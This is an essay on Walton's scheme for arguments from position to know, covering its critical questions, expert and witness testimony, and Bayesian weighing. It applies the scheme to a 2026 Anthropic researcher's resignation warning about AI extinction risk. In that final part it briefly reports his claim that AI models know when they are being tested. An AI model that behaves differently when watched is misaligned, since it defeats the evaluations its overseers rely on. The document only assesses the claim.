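# The Argument from Position to Know: Walton's Scheme for Weighing Insider Testimony

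## What is an argument from position to know?

In an argument from position to know, a person accepts a claim because someone in a position to know whether it is true has asserted it. People rely on such arguments when they cannot look for themselves. For example, a traveller asks a local for directions, a court hears a witness, and an outsider learns from an employee what goes on inside a company. The source needs access to the facts, often from having been there, but does not need special training.

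The standard account comes from Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument from the 1980s until his death in 2020. Walton described arguments using argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. A scheme consists of premises and a conclusion, with blanks for the particulars, and usually a list of standard questions called critical questions. The conclusion is suspended if nobody answers them well. The study of such patterns goes back to Aristotle, but Arthur Hastings first attached critical questions to them in his 1963 doctoral thesis. Walton adopted this format in *Argumentation Schemes for Presumptive Reasoning* (1996), which covers about thirty schemes. He then wrote *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), now the standard reference, with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. Its compendium begins with position to know and contains 60 main schemes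 and 44 sub-schemes, according to Lumer's count in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton’s Argument Schemes* (2022).

### The scheme and its critical questions

Slightly reworded, the scheme runs as follows.

- Premise: source *a* is in a position to know about a subject *S*, and proposition *A* belongs to *S*.
- Premise: *a* asserts that *A* is true.
- Conclusion: one may take *A* to be true.

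The same pattern applies when a source asserts that *A* is false. In the 2008 book, the conclusion is that *A* is true, without qualification, while elsewhere Walton adds "plausibly". Lumer complains that such choices look arbitrary across the whole compendium. The softer wording fits the theory better, since Walton never meant the conclusion to be final.

Three critical questions go with the scheme:

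1. The position question: is *a* in a position to know whether *A* is true?
2. The honesty question: is *a* an honest, trustworthy and reliable source?
3. The assertion question: did *a* in fact assert that *A* is true?

*Two Types of Argument from Position to Know* (Botting, 2018) explains that Walton and his co-authors divide the honesty question further, saying that the source should be unbiased, honest and conscientious. A source can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A biased source leans towards one answer whatever the facts, but may be sincere about it. A dishonest source says what she does not believe. A careless source believes what she says but has not checked it.

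In Walton's example, a visitor looking for City Hall asks a passer-by who seems to know the streets. She says it is over that way, and he accepts her answer. If she turns out to be a tourist who got off the train an hour ago, she was not in a position to know, and he no longer has a reason to go that way. If she has lived in the town all her life but owns a café on the road she recommended, enjoys misleading strangers, or waved an arm without looking up from her phone, he has little reason to trust her answer, even though she knows the streets. He may also have misheard her, and she was giving him directions to the concert hall.

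In each of these cases, the visitor has no more reason to believe the claim than he did before he asked, but he has not learned that City Hall is somewhere else. The tourist may have guessed right, and the road past the café may be the right road.

*A functional perspective on argumentation schemes*, a paper on preparing such arguments for use by software, names three ways to attack an argument. In its example, Ms Peters is in a position to know whether Mr Jones was at a party and asserts that he was. An opponent can undermine the argument by showing that a premise is false, say because Ms Peters went home early and could not have seen who came later. He can undercut it by showing that the inference fails in this case even though the premises hold, perhaps because she had promised Mr Jones an alibi. Or he can rebut it by giving a separate reason to think that Mr Jones was not there. Only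 a rebuttal counts against the conclusion itself, and none of Walton's three questions is aimed at finding one, so an opponent who wants to deny the claim has to find evidence of his own.

The position and assertion questions only test the two premises. Lumer observes that any premise of any argument can be tested this way, and Botting adds that a good answer supplies backing for a premise without adding anything new to the argument. The questions are still worth asking precisely, because a passer-by may know the old town thoroughly but not have heard that the council moved last year. She is then in a position to know about the subject in general but not about this proposition.

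Honesty, by contrast, appears in neither premise. A passer-by can know where City Hall is and say exactly what the visitor heard, yet be lying. Answering the honesty question therefore requires a fact about the source that was not in the original argument, and that fact changes the argument's strength. The source's own assurance that she is trustworthy will not help. Botting finds three things that might: her record of being right, the evidence from which she formed her view, or the endorsement of other people, which must itself ultimately rest on a record or evidence.

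### Presumption, proof and probability

The scheme's conclusion is a presumption, a claim that people accept for now and that an objector must give reason to drop. Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, a friendly critique of the 1996 book, places presumption between assertion and assumption. Someone who asserts a claim takes on the burden of proof, the duty to support it, while someone who assumes it for the sake of argument takes on no duty. A presumption shifts the duty to the hearer, who must produce a rebuttal if he lets the claim stand and later wants to reject it. This suits practical life, where people have to act before the evidence is in, as the visitor does when he chooses a street without first surveying the town.

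An argument from position to know, such as one that relies on a passer-by's directions, is defeasible, which means it is reasonable to accept on present information but may have to be withdrawn when more comes in. In a valid deduction, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and nothing learned later can undermine the step. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, takes an example from a leading logic textbook: if a defendant has a good lawyer he will go free; he has a good lawyer; therefore he will go free. The textbook treats the argument as deductively valid. Walton objects that hardly anybody means the "if" so strictly, because the other side may have a better lawyer, or all the evidence. The sensible conclusion is that the defendant will go free unless an exception turns up.

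Arguments from position to know are harder to distinguish from statistical inferences, since statistical conclusions are also defeasible. Walton nevertheless denied that these arguments are probabilistic, and Lumer explains Walton's reason in order to attack it. Suppose the passer-by's word makes it 0.8 probable that City Hall lies to the north, and therefore 0.2 probable that it does not. If a second passer-by, just as well placed to know, says that it does not lie to the north, the same reasoning gives her claim a probability of 0.8. Under the probability calculus, one proposition cannot have a probability of both 0.2 and 0.8, so Walton concluded that arguments from position to know must use some other kind of reasoning.

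Lumer replies convincingly that anyone who reasons with probabilities must use all the relevant information, so a calculation based on the first passer-by's word alone is out of date once the second has spoken. If the two are equally reliable and nothing else separates them, their statements cancel out and the visitor knows no more than before. The difficulty actually arises for Walton's scheme, which, applied twice, allows the visitor to take City Hall to be in the north and also not to be. None of the scheme's critical questions concerns other sources, though the related scheme for expert opinion has one that does.

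Blair also doubts Walton's description of presumptive reasoning as inherently tentative. If a specialist who has looked inside a patient's arthritic knee prescribes the standard drug, and nothing in the patient's condition makes it unsuitable, the presumption that the patient should take it is strong. Blair prefers to say that any presumption, however strong, is open to defeat in principle. This distinguishes presumptive reasoning from deduction but not from induction, and Blair admits to having no sharp line between presumption and induction. The remaining distinctive feature of Walton's account is how it divides duties between the two people in a discussion.

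### Who has to produce the evidence?

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, adopt Blair's later explanation of why a hearer should feel bound by a presumption. If he grants the premises and can name no exception but still refuses the conclusion, he must believe in some exception for which he has no evidence, and so he is treating the less plausible view as the more plausible one.

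That leaves open what it takes to lift the presumption. Suppose the visitor's companion asks whether the passer-by is honest. Is that enough to stop the visitor setting off, or must the companion first point to some sign of dishonesty? In the 1996 book, Walton held that asking is enough. An appropriate critical question returns the burden of proof to the person who made the argument, and the presumption lapses until that person replies. The philosopher Robert Pinto disagreed. He held that critical questions show a critic where damaging evidence might lie, but that the presumption stands until the critic finds it.

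Godden and Walton keep both accounts and match them to different questions. A critic needs no evidence to question something the argument takes for granted, but does need evidence for a question that amounts to an allegation, because it implies a claim, and people who make claims must support them. This division grew out of work on the expert-opinion scheme, but it also applies easily here. The visitor's argument assumes that the passer-by knows the streets and that she said what he thinks she said, so the position and assertion questions fit Walton's original account. The companion only has to ask "How do you know she's from here?" to oblige the visitor to answer. "Isn't she lying?" is an accusation, so it fits Pinto's account, and the companion should have some grounds for it.

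The sorting is less tidy than this suggests. Godden and Walton find, in discussing a scheme for practical reasoning, that the same question can be a mild probe or a real objection, depending on how the critic means it. The same seems true of the honesty question, particularly where it concerns care. The companion can ask "Did she seem sure?" without accusing anyone. The visitor can answer that she did, and on Godden and Walton's view even an answer this perfunctory restores the presumption. The companion must then show that the answer is not good enough, and for that he will need evidence after all.

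The two accounts thus tend to agree when both parties know something about the source. They differ when nobody knows anything about her, as is usually the case with a passer-by. If asking whether she is honest is enough, she loses her standing as soon as somebody asks, because no one can answer for her. If the critic must bring evidence against her, she keeps her standing, because no one has any.

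Any answer can prompt another question, which makes it unclear when the questioning may stop. Godden and Walton do not think that good answers to all the listed questions settle the evaluation, because the questions cover only the typical ways in which an argument of a given type goes wrong, and the argument may still have an unusual flaw. An evaluation can be complete only relative to the information at hand, and a line of questioning ends when one side can no longer meet its burden. Walton also observes that appeals to expert opinion typically become fallacious when the person making them cuts the questioning short.

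### Does the scheme justify its conclusion?

Rules about burdens settle who must speak next. Whether the conclusion is likely to be true is another matter, and here Lumer finds the theory wanting. Take the scheme and write a good answer to the honesty question into it as a third premise. The source is in a position to know, she is honest, and she asserted the claim. No critical question remains, yet the conclusion still does not follow. She may never have looked into the matter, or have looked and made a mistake, or have forgotten what she found. A generally honest person may have a special reason to lie today. What would connect the premises to the conclusion is a generalisation about how often such people are right, and the scheme leaves it out. Lumer puts it in, with a safeguard:

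- When an honest person asserts something within her competence, it is true in the great majority of cases, about 95 per cent.
- The hearer has no better information about the source or the claim.
- So the claim has a probability of 0.95.

Lumer finds that 79 of the 104 schemes in the compendium fail to secure a true or probable conclusion as they stand. He counts position to know among eighteen that fairly simple additions would repair. Walton, Reed and Macagno had considered filling such gaps but thought it dangerous, because a speaker may reject a premise that someone else has supplied for her. Lumer answers that this worry is about what a speaker meant, whereas a template for good arguments should show everything a careful listener has to check. He also denies that questions and answers can replace the missing premise. A bad argument does not improve because the listener is too naive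 to question it, and people can judge the arguments of long-dead authors, who bear no burden and answer no questions.

Walton had already faced a version of this challenge in 2004, when a doctoral student, Wen Xue-Feng, asked him after a lecture in Guangzhou how he had constructed the schemes. Walton took the question to be about their justification too. He answered that researchers collect real arguments from editorials, news reports and similar sources, especially arguments of types that logicians had long classed as fallacies. They compare the examples and form hypotheses about the premises each type contains and the questions to ask to find where it fails, which they refine as they find more cases. Walton acknowledges that these schemes do not yet have a systematic justification like the one logicians can give for deduction.

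This defence handles the missing premise fairly well. Walton himself writes the link into the expert-opinion scheme, as a rule that if an expert asserts something within her field, one may plausibly take it to be true. A matching rule for position to know is easy to supply. But the rule only permits the inference, without showing that inferences of this kind usually reach true conclusions. A collection of newspaper arguments can't show this either. It can show how people reason and where they make mistakes, but to find out how often well-placed sources are right, somebody has to compare what they said with the facts.

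Walton came closer to an answer in a 2013 paper with Giovanni Sartor, which defends the expert-opinion scheme by arguing that expertise tends to produce true beliefs and that people usually say what they believe. Much the same argument could be made for people who have access to the relevant information. Lumer welcomes this new direction but considers the argument only a sketch.

He is right that the worth of an argument from position to know ultimately depends on a frequency. But his own repair is less complete than it looks. He cites no evidence for the 95 per cent, and one figure is unlikely to cover a stranger giving directions, a witness to a crime and an employee who has fallen out with her employer. Hearers seldom know the frequency that the probabilistic version requires. Walton's three questions at least direct them to facts about a particular source that would raise or lower it,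 though good answers to all three do not yield a probability.

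## How does it differ from an appeal to expert opinion, and how strong is either?

Suppose a hospital patient falls in the night and her family want to know why. A nurse tells them that she saw a colleague give the patient a sedative at ten o'clock. A pharmacologist who has never met the patient tells them that this sedative leaves people unsteady for hours. The family have reason to believe the nurse because she was in the room. Their reason to believe the pharmacologist is that she has studied what sedatives do, which standing at the bedside would not have taught her.

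The family appeal to expert opinion when they believe the pharmacologist, because they accept a claim on the word of someone with specialist knowledge of the field. Walton treats this as a subtype of argument from position to know, since in both cases the hearer relies on someone better placed to tell whether the claim is true. An expert needs the competence to judge the facts in addition to the access that is enough for a witness.

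The pharmacologist is guessing if she says that the patient received the sedative. When the nurse says that the sedative caused the fall, she is giving an opinion that requires training. Nurses have some of that training, so the same person can speak as a witness in one sentence and as an expert in the next. A listener who rightly trusts the first sentence may not notice that the second needs different support.

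### Six questions instead of three

Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, gives the current form of the expert-opinion scheme:

- Premise: source *E* is an expert in a subject domain *S* that contains proposition *A*.
- Premise: *E* asserts that *A* is true.
- Conclusion: *A* is true.

Only the first premise differs from the scheme for position to know. The critical questions differ more, because there are six of them.

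| Question for expert opinion | In the pharmacologist's case | Nearest question for position to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is *E* as an expert? | How well does she know pharmacology? | Position |
| Field: is *E* an expert in the field that *A* is in? | Does she work on sedatives or on antibiotics? | Position |
| Opinion: what did *E* assert that implies *A*? | Did she say that the drug makes people unsteady, or that it can? | Assertion |
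| Trustworthiness: is *E* personally reliable as a source? | Does the manufacturer pay her? | Honesty |
| Consistency: is *A* consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other pharmacologists agree? | None |
| Backup evidence: is *E*'s assertion based on evidence? | Are there trials behind what she says? | None |

The position question becomes two questions because a person can be an expert in the wrong field. The last two questions have no counterpart in the position-to-know scheme because an expert's claim normally rests on evidence that her colleagues can also examine. A nurse who was alone with the patient has no colleague who can examine what she saw, and if asked for evidence, she can only repeat that she saw it happen.

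Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, divides the burden of proof here much as Godden and Walton do. The person relying on the expert has to provide backup evidence if asked, while a critic who doubts the expert's reliability, or says that other experts disagree, has to support the objection before it counts.

### Testing a witness

Walton's 2008 book with Reed and Macagno has a separate scheme for witness testimony. It keeps the two premises about position and assertion and adds a third, that the witness is telling the truth as she knows it. The conclusion is that one may plausibly take the claim to be true. Five critical questions follow:

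1. Is the witness's account internally consistent?
2. Does it fit the known facts of the case, on evidence other than her own?
3. Does it fit what other witnesses have independently said?
4. Is there some bias in her account?
5. How plausible is the claim itself?

These questions are more useful to a stranger than the three for position to know. The family may not know whether the nurse is honest, but they can notice that she first said ten o'clock and later said midnight, or that the drug chart shows no sedative that evening, which might give them a reason to think her claim is false. With the plausibility question, they can also ask for more evidence from a nurse who reports a stranger in a surgeon's mask than from one who reports a routine dose. No question on the list directly concerns her eyesight or memory, though a lawyer would ask about both.

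### Are experts worth believing?

All these schemes assume that a well-placed source's word gives a claim some support. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) denies this for experts. Mizrahi argues that an appeal to expert opinion is weak unless the expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it does not. By "weak" Mizrahi means that the argument gives its conclusion little or no support to begin with, not just that it is defeasible.

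The main evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study, published in 2005, of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who did only slightly better than chance and much worse than simple decision procedures. Mizrahi adds findings that the journalist David Freedman collected in 2010. Researchers reject about two-thirds of the results in top medical journals within a few years, one diagnosis in twelve is wrong enough to risk serious harm, and tax returns prepared by professionals contain errors more often than those prepared by other people. Robyn Dawes found that clinical psychologists get no better results from therapy than non-experts do. The evidence also includes individual cases, such as the 1989 announcement by the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, which nobody could replicate. Mizrahi argues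 that we should not trust experts who do about as well as a watch that is right 55 per cent of the time, since nobody would trust the watch.

The evidence is mixed. An error rate of one dangerously wrong diagnosis in twelve means that eleven in twelve are not dangerously wrong. Botting points out that the findings on tax returns and therapy compare experts with non-experts, not with chance, and both groups may be doing well. The watch is also a poor comparison. A watch face shows 720 different minutes, so a random guess would be exactly right about 0.14 per cent of the time, and a watch that was right 55 per cent of the time would be very informative. Tetlock's study is the only item that clearly supports the second premise. It concerns forecasts of political and economic events, which are harder than a pharmacologist's description of a common sedative because feedback is slow and the outcome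 depends on many people.

Walton replies that Mizrahi has attacked an incomplete version of the argument. "Expert *E* says that *A*, therefore *A*" leaves out what the critical questions bring in, which Walton treats as further premises. The argument becomes stronger as the family get good answers about the pharmacologist's field, her evidence and her colleagues' views. Walton and Mizrahi agree that if the family accept her conclusion merely because of her title, they commit the fallacy of appeal to authority.

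Mizrahi anticipated this reply and answered it with a dilemma. Either other experts agree with the pharmacologist or they do not. If they do not, that is a stronger reason to reject her claim than her word is to accept it. If they do, the family accept the claim partly because experts agree, and no longer just because she says so. The same goes for backup evidence, since once the family know it exists, they can appeal to it directly. Botting thinks that this wins the debate by definition. If answers to critical questions turn the argument into something else, Mizrahi's complaint is only about what to call it. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, likewise finds that the two sides mean different things by "expert" and "opinion". The family also still depend on the pharmacologist, because they cannot read a drug trial and they know that there are trials only because she told them.

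Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, raises a more awkward objection. Mizrahi did not run the studies of expertise, so the evidence that experts are unreliable comes from experts on expertise. If the conclusion is right, that evidence is worthless. Mizrahi answers that the argument appeals to the experiments, not to anyone's opinion of them, and later added that it requires only professional trust, meaning trust that the researchers followed proper procedures. Botting finds this fragile because readers have only the researchers' word that the experiments took place. And if careful procedures leave other experts so often wrong, it is unclear why they should protect these researchers from error.

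The difference between a witness and an expert gives Mizrahi a better answer than either of these. When Tetlock reports how many forecasts came true, he is mostly telling readers what he counted. His report is closer to the nurse's testimony than to the pharmacologist's, and none of Mizrahi's evidence counts against testimony like the nurse's. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, a reply to Botting, Mizrahi (2019) insists that a source in a position to know need not be an expert, a point that would help him here. It does not entirely rescue the argument, since designing and interpreting such a study takes judgement. But it does mean that someone could accept everything Mizrahi says about experts and still believe the nurse.

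### The barometer and the promise of truth

Botting thinks that "argument from position to know" covers two different arguments whose strengths are almost independent of each other.

One of them is inductive. The hearer finds that nearly everything the source has said in the past was true, and infers that her latest statement is probably true too. Botting observes that her character is then irrelevant to the inference. An inveterate liar might be so confused about the world that her attempts to deceive nearly always come out true, and anyone who knew her record could rely on her as he would on a barometer, without assessing her honesty. So the sub-questions about bias, honesty and care matter only as clues to reliability, and a hearer who knows the record can skip them. But he seldom knows it. The family have never checked this nurse's statements, and they ask whether she is honest because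 they have no better clue.

The other argument rests on authority and does not require a track record. To understand someone as asserting that the cat is on the mat, a hearer must assume she is trying to say something true. People could not make sense of one another unless they also assumed that such attempts usually succeed. Botting therefore argues that merely understanding her gives the hearer a reason to believe that the cat is on the mat, namely that she said so. He would have the same reason to believe anything else she asserted. The reason no longer holds if he has evidence that she is not trying to be truthful, or if he already knows that the claim is false. If she also has a good record, he has two separate reasons and can weigh them together. A bad record weakens both, because it suggests that she is not trustworthy. But the authority argument can hold even where no record is possible,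 as when a theologian speaks about matters that nobody can verify.

This explains why people are entitled to believe a stranger about small things, but it helps less when a lot depends on the answer. Botting grants that the reason justifies belief only because most assertions are true, and most assertions are about everyday matters. The rate may be much lower for accusations, sales pitches and statements by people who expect a lawsuit, so the authority argument also depends on how often assertions of the kind in question are true.

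Under Botting's rule of doubt-preservation, which applies to both types, testimony cannot justify more confidence in the hearer than the speaker expressed. If the pharmacologist says "it was probably the sedative", the family may conclude that it probably was, but should not be certain of it. Botting uses the rule against Mizrahi, arguing that economists' forecasts and doctors' diagnoses are tentative, so it is no surprise that they fail to justify outright belief. They may still justify a tentative belief, or a bet at even odds, in which case the argument strongly supports a modest conclusion. Walton's scheme needs some revision to allow for this, since its second premise covers only unqualified assertions.

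The rule is sound but does not do all that Botting wants from it. It sets an upper limit on the hearer's confidence but does not show that the speaker's own confidence was reasonable. Fleischmann and Pons surely knew that they might be wrong, as any scientist does, but they could know that without telling their audience, and Mizrahi's complaint is about confident experts who turn out to be wrong. The limit also applies only when the hearer has nothing but the speaker's word to go on. If two nurses who have not spoken to each other each say they are fairly sure they saw the wrong drug on the trolley, the family can reasonably be surer than either nurse.

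### Adding up the evidence

Walton's theory cannot measure how much surer an argument should make us. *On a razor's edge* gives the example of a marble statue of a youth that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 for seven million dollars as an ancient Greek work. A geologist traced the marble to the island of Thasos with 90 per cent probability. Another, Stanley Margolis, found that the surface had changed in a way that would take centuries, which seemed to rule out a forger. Then a marine chemist, Miriam Kastner, produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Each report plainly ought to raise or lower one's confidence, but Walton admits that the Carneades argumentation system does not solve the problem of how arguments accumulate. Its ordinary standard of proof compares only the strongest argument on each side, so a second expert's argument adds nothing if it is no stronger than the first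 on the same side.

Probability theory has a method for weighing such testimony. Suppose the family think there is a 10 per cent chance that the patient received the wrong drug, and a nurse then says that this happened. If it did, the nurse had a 60 per cent chance of saying so, because she might have missed it or kept quiet. If it did not, she had a 6 per cent chance of saying so anyway, through a mistake or a grudge. In a thousand such cases, 100 patients would have received the wrong drug, and 60 of their nurses would say so. In the other 900 cases, 54 nurses would wrongly say the same. So 60 of the 114 accusations would be true, and the family should now put the chance at about 53 per cent.

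Now take a nurse who is just as likely to speak up when the accusation is true but has a 30 per cent chance of making it when it is false. She makes 270 false accusations alongside the 60 true ones, so her word raises the chance that the accusation is true only to about 18 per cent. The two nurses are equally good at noticing and reporting real errors. They differ in how often they would make the same accusation if nothing had happened, which is what a hearer is trying to find out when he asks about bias, grudges and carelessness.

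The example also shows that Mizrahi's first premise is ambiguous. The second nurse's testimony nearly doubles the probability of the claim, but the claim is still probably false. Her testimony makes it "significantly more likely" compared with its earlier probability, but not if the standard is even odds. Testimony can therefore be useful evidence without being enough to justify belief, particularly when the claim was unlikely to begin with.

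For several sources it is easier to work with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes this form:

odds after hearing the source = odds before × (chance she says it if true ÷ chance she says it if false)

The family start at odds of 1 to 9. The first nurse's ratio is 60 to 6, or 10, so her testimony raises the odds to 10 to 9, the same 53 per cent as before. If another equally reliable nurse independently says the same thing, the family multiply by 10 again, which raises the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent.

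"Independently" here means that, whether the claim is true or false, the second nurse's chance of making it does not depend on whether the first nurse made it. If she is only repeating what the first nurse told her, she would say it whether it was true or false. Her ratio is then 1, and the figure stays at 53 per cent however many colleagues she passes the story on to. Often the family will not know whether she is repeating the story. If there is an even chance that she is, the two statements together raise the figure to about 63 per cent, much nearer to the result for one nurse than for two. Agreement between independent nurses is stronger evidence because they would rarely make the same false accusation, whereas a false story can easily spread from one nurse to another.

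Sources can also share a weakness without having spoken to each other, for instance if several doctors trained on the same poor course. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested how people handle this, using a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth, an unreliable one answers at random, and the hearer revises his opinion of both the claim and the source. Suppose he gives a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true and the source a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. When she asserts the claim, his belief in it rises to 56 per cent, but his trust in her falls to about 38 per cent because she has said something unlikely. When an independent source of the same kind agrees, his belief in the claim rises to 79 per cent and his trust in the first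 source recovers to 53 per cent. The participants' trust fell and recovered in the same way, then fell again when they learned that the sources had a common background.

Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, had already turned Walton's expert-opinion scheme into a model of this kind. Their version separates expertise, which determines whether the source's beliefs are accurate, from trustworthiness, which determines whether she reports them honestly. In two experiments, participants read short dialogues in which one character passed on a source's claim to another, and rated from 0 to 100 how convinced that character should be. The ratings were broadly consistent with the model. According to Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, its predictions in this study and a related one accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in average ratings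 between conditions. The fit is close, but averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, and Harris and colleagues fitted some of the model's values to the data. The result describes how people weigh experts' claims and does not measure how often experts are right.

Young and de‐Wit changed the model's treatment of dishonesty. In the earlier version, an untrustworthy source says the opposite of what she believes. Most biased people instead say whatever suits their side, which is sometimes true. In their first study, 145 British participants judged what a character should believe about a government policy after hearing the view of a construction worker or the head of a research institute. Either source might favour the government, the opposition or neither. The average answer in every condition was within 10 points of the model's prediction on a 100-point scale.

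The model can also be used to weigh testimony against interest. Suppose the sedative's manufacturer pays the pharmacologist, and the family think there is an 80 per cent chance that she will call the drug safe because of the money, whatever she believes. If the money doesn't influence her, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that she knows the answer, and otherwise she guesses. They start out 50 per cent sure that the drug is safe. If she says it is safe, they should become only 54 per cent sure, since she would probably have said so anyway, but if she says it is dangerous, they should be 90 per cent sure that it is.

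## What does the scheme say about Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data before anyone adapts it for use. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and it would be self-improving if it could build its own successors. The seven-post thread had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

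Few of those readers could see inside either company, so they had to decide how much to trust his account. The answer differs by claim, because his job put him in a position to know only some of what he wrote about.

### Report, judgement and forecast

Readers took three main claims from the thread:

- Report: the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and many executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.
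- Judgement: OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly.
- Forecast: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The report is ordinary testimony from position to know. Coxon wrote that he had heard these people express fear, and hearing a colleague say something takes no special training. The same goes for his remark to Axios that models now know when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

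Coxon's judgement is partly about things he could observe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understand the risks, in his account, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful. The rest of the judgement concerns how much danger a company may impose on other people, and who should decide. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. A pretraining researcher is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether they should.

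Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His judgement of Anthropic therefore rests on an expectation about how companies behave in a race. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but "insider" describes him better if a whistleblower is someone who reports specific wrongdoing or danger.

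The forecast needs the most support. Coxon wrote that there will soon be superhuman systems that "can hack anything", and someone who trains models for a living can see how fast they are improving. But predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will wipe out humanity by then, as Davila Montenegro (2026) notes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Each step needs its own argument. An appeal to Coxon's authority on the later steps would have to use the expert-opinion scheme, and it would be weak on the field question, because pretraining is not the study of how societies collapse or survive.

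Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, similarly distinguishes what Coxon is "in a position to speak to" from what is "out of his expertise" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus thinks that after three years at the two companies, Coxon can presumably testify to views that are common there, though not universal. He sees less reason to trust the companies' staff on how the world works outside their technical field, and complains that nobody in their camp, Coxon included, has explained convincingly how a superintelligence would kill every human. Marcus's own assurance that readers need not worry about this scenario is also a forecast, and like Coxon's, it depends on the arguments for it.

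### Was he in a position to know?

Nobody seriously disputes Coxon's role. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he was on Anthropic's pretraining team until the day he left. People have disagreed about how long he was there.

Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in a reply included in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo accepts the four months but also repeats a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Marcus says that people hostile to Coxon spread lies about his tenure, possibly taken from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

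Four months is the most likely figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic. He gave it on the record, Anthropic could easily have contradicted it, and it fits his statement that he left two months before the six-month point at which employees start to own their shares. The figure is self-reported, but the exact length matters little because any of these figures would mean he spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

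Even six weeks would be long enough for Coxon to report how worried his colleagues were. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) summarises a CNN article in which a researcher who had recently left another AI company said that a few hours among AI insiders are enough to learn how many of them are worried. A short stay matters more to Coxon's judgement, because four months gives an employee few chances to see what a company does when safety and speed conflict. It also matters to his claim, made a week later, that Anthropic "largely initiated" the race towards self-improving AI and that OpenAI dropped projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. He could have watched OpenAI's reaction from the inside, but he could only have learned from others what Anthropic's leaders had been thinking before he arrived.

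Coxon's role also limits what he was in a position to know. He trained models and did not work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. If he says alignment work is falling behind, he is probably relying on colleagues who do it.

### What did he assert?

Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade described other people's belief that AI "could" kill everyone. He attached no probability to it. Several headlines overstated this. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) presents him as revealing a date. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) is more alarming than his posts. The worst is Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026). The 10 per cent came from an Anthropic colleague, Evan Hubinger, who was speaking of the next ten years, not of 2030.

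Errors ran the other way too. In the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he warns that "some" people in AI development hold this belief, but he wrote "the people building AI", which sounds like most or all of them. The difference matters because fear among a few researchers would be much less remarkable than fear across the industry. According to the report's headline, he spent three years "at the lab", but the text divides that time between two companies.

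Coxon has also made forecasts. Marcus describes him telling the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In an online question session that Slashdot summarises, he wrote that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, "could go live in the 2030s if we aren't careful". He also thought that going slower could reduce the risk to zero, though this would take "radical action". So he does hold a version of the forecast, but he qualifies it with "might" or "if" and doesn't settle on a date. Readers who conclude with certainty that AI will kill them by 2030 are more confident than Coxon, which Botting's rule of doubt-preservation forbids.

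### Honesty, money and prior conviction

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but that is weak evidence because anyone running a stunt would write the same. His finances are better evidence. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". According to Nolan, the company was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying silent for two more months might have made him a lot of money.

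He still owns equity in OpenAI, however, and OpenAI was planning a listing of its own. He may profit from his thread if frightening warnings convince investors that AI is powerful, but he will probably lose money if they lead to a ban on improving models, which he suggested might be necessary for a time. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger, so the OpenAI shares are a poor explanation of why he spoke.

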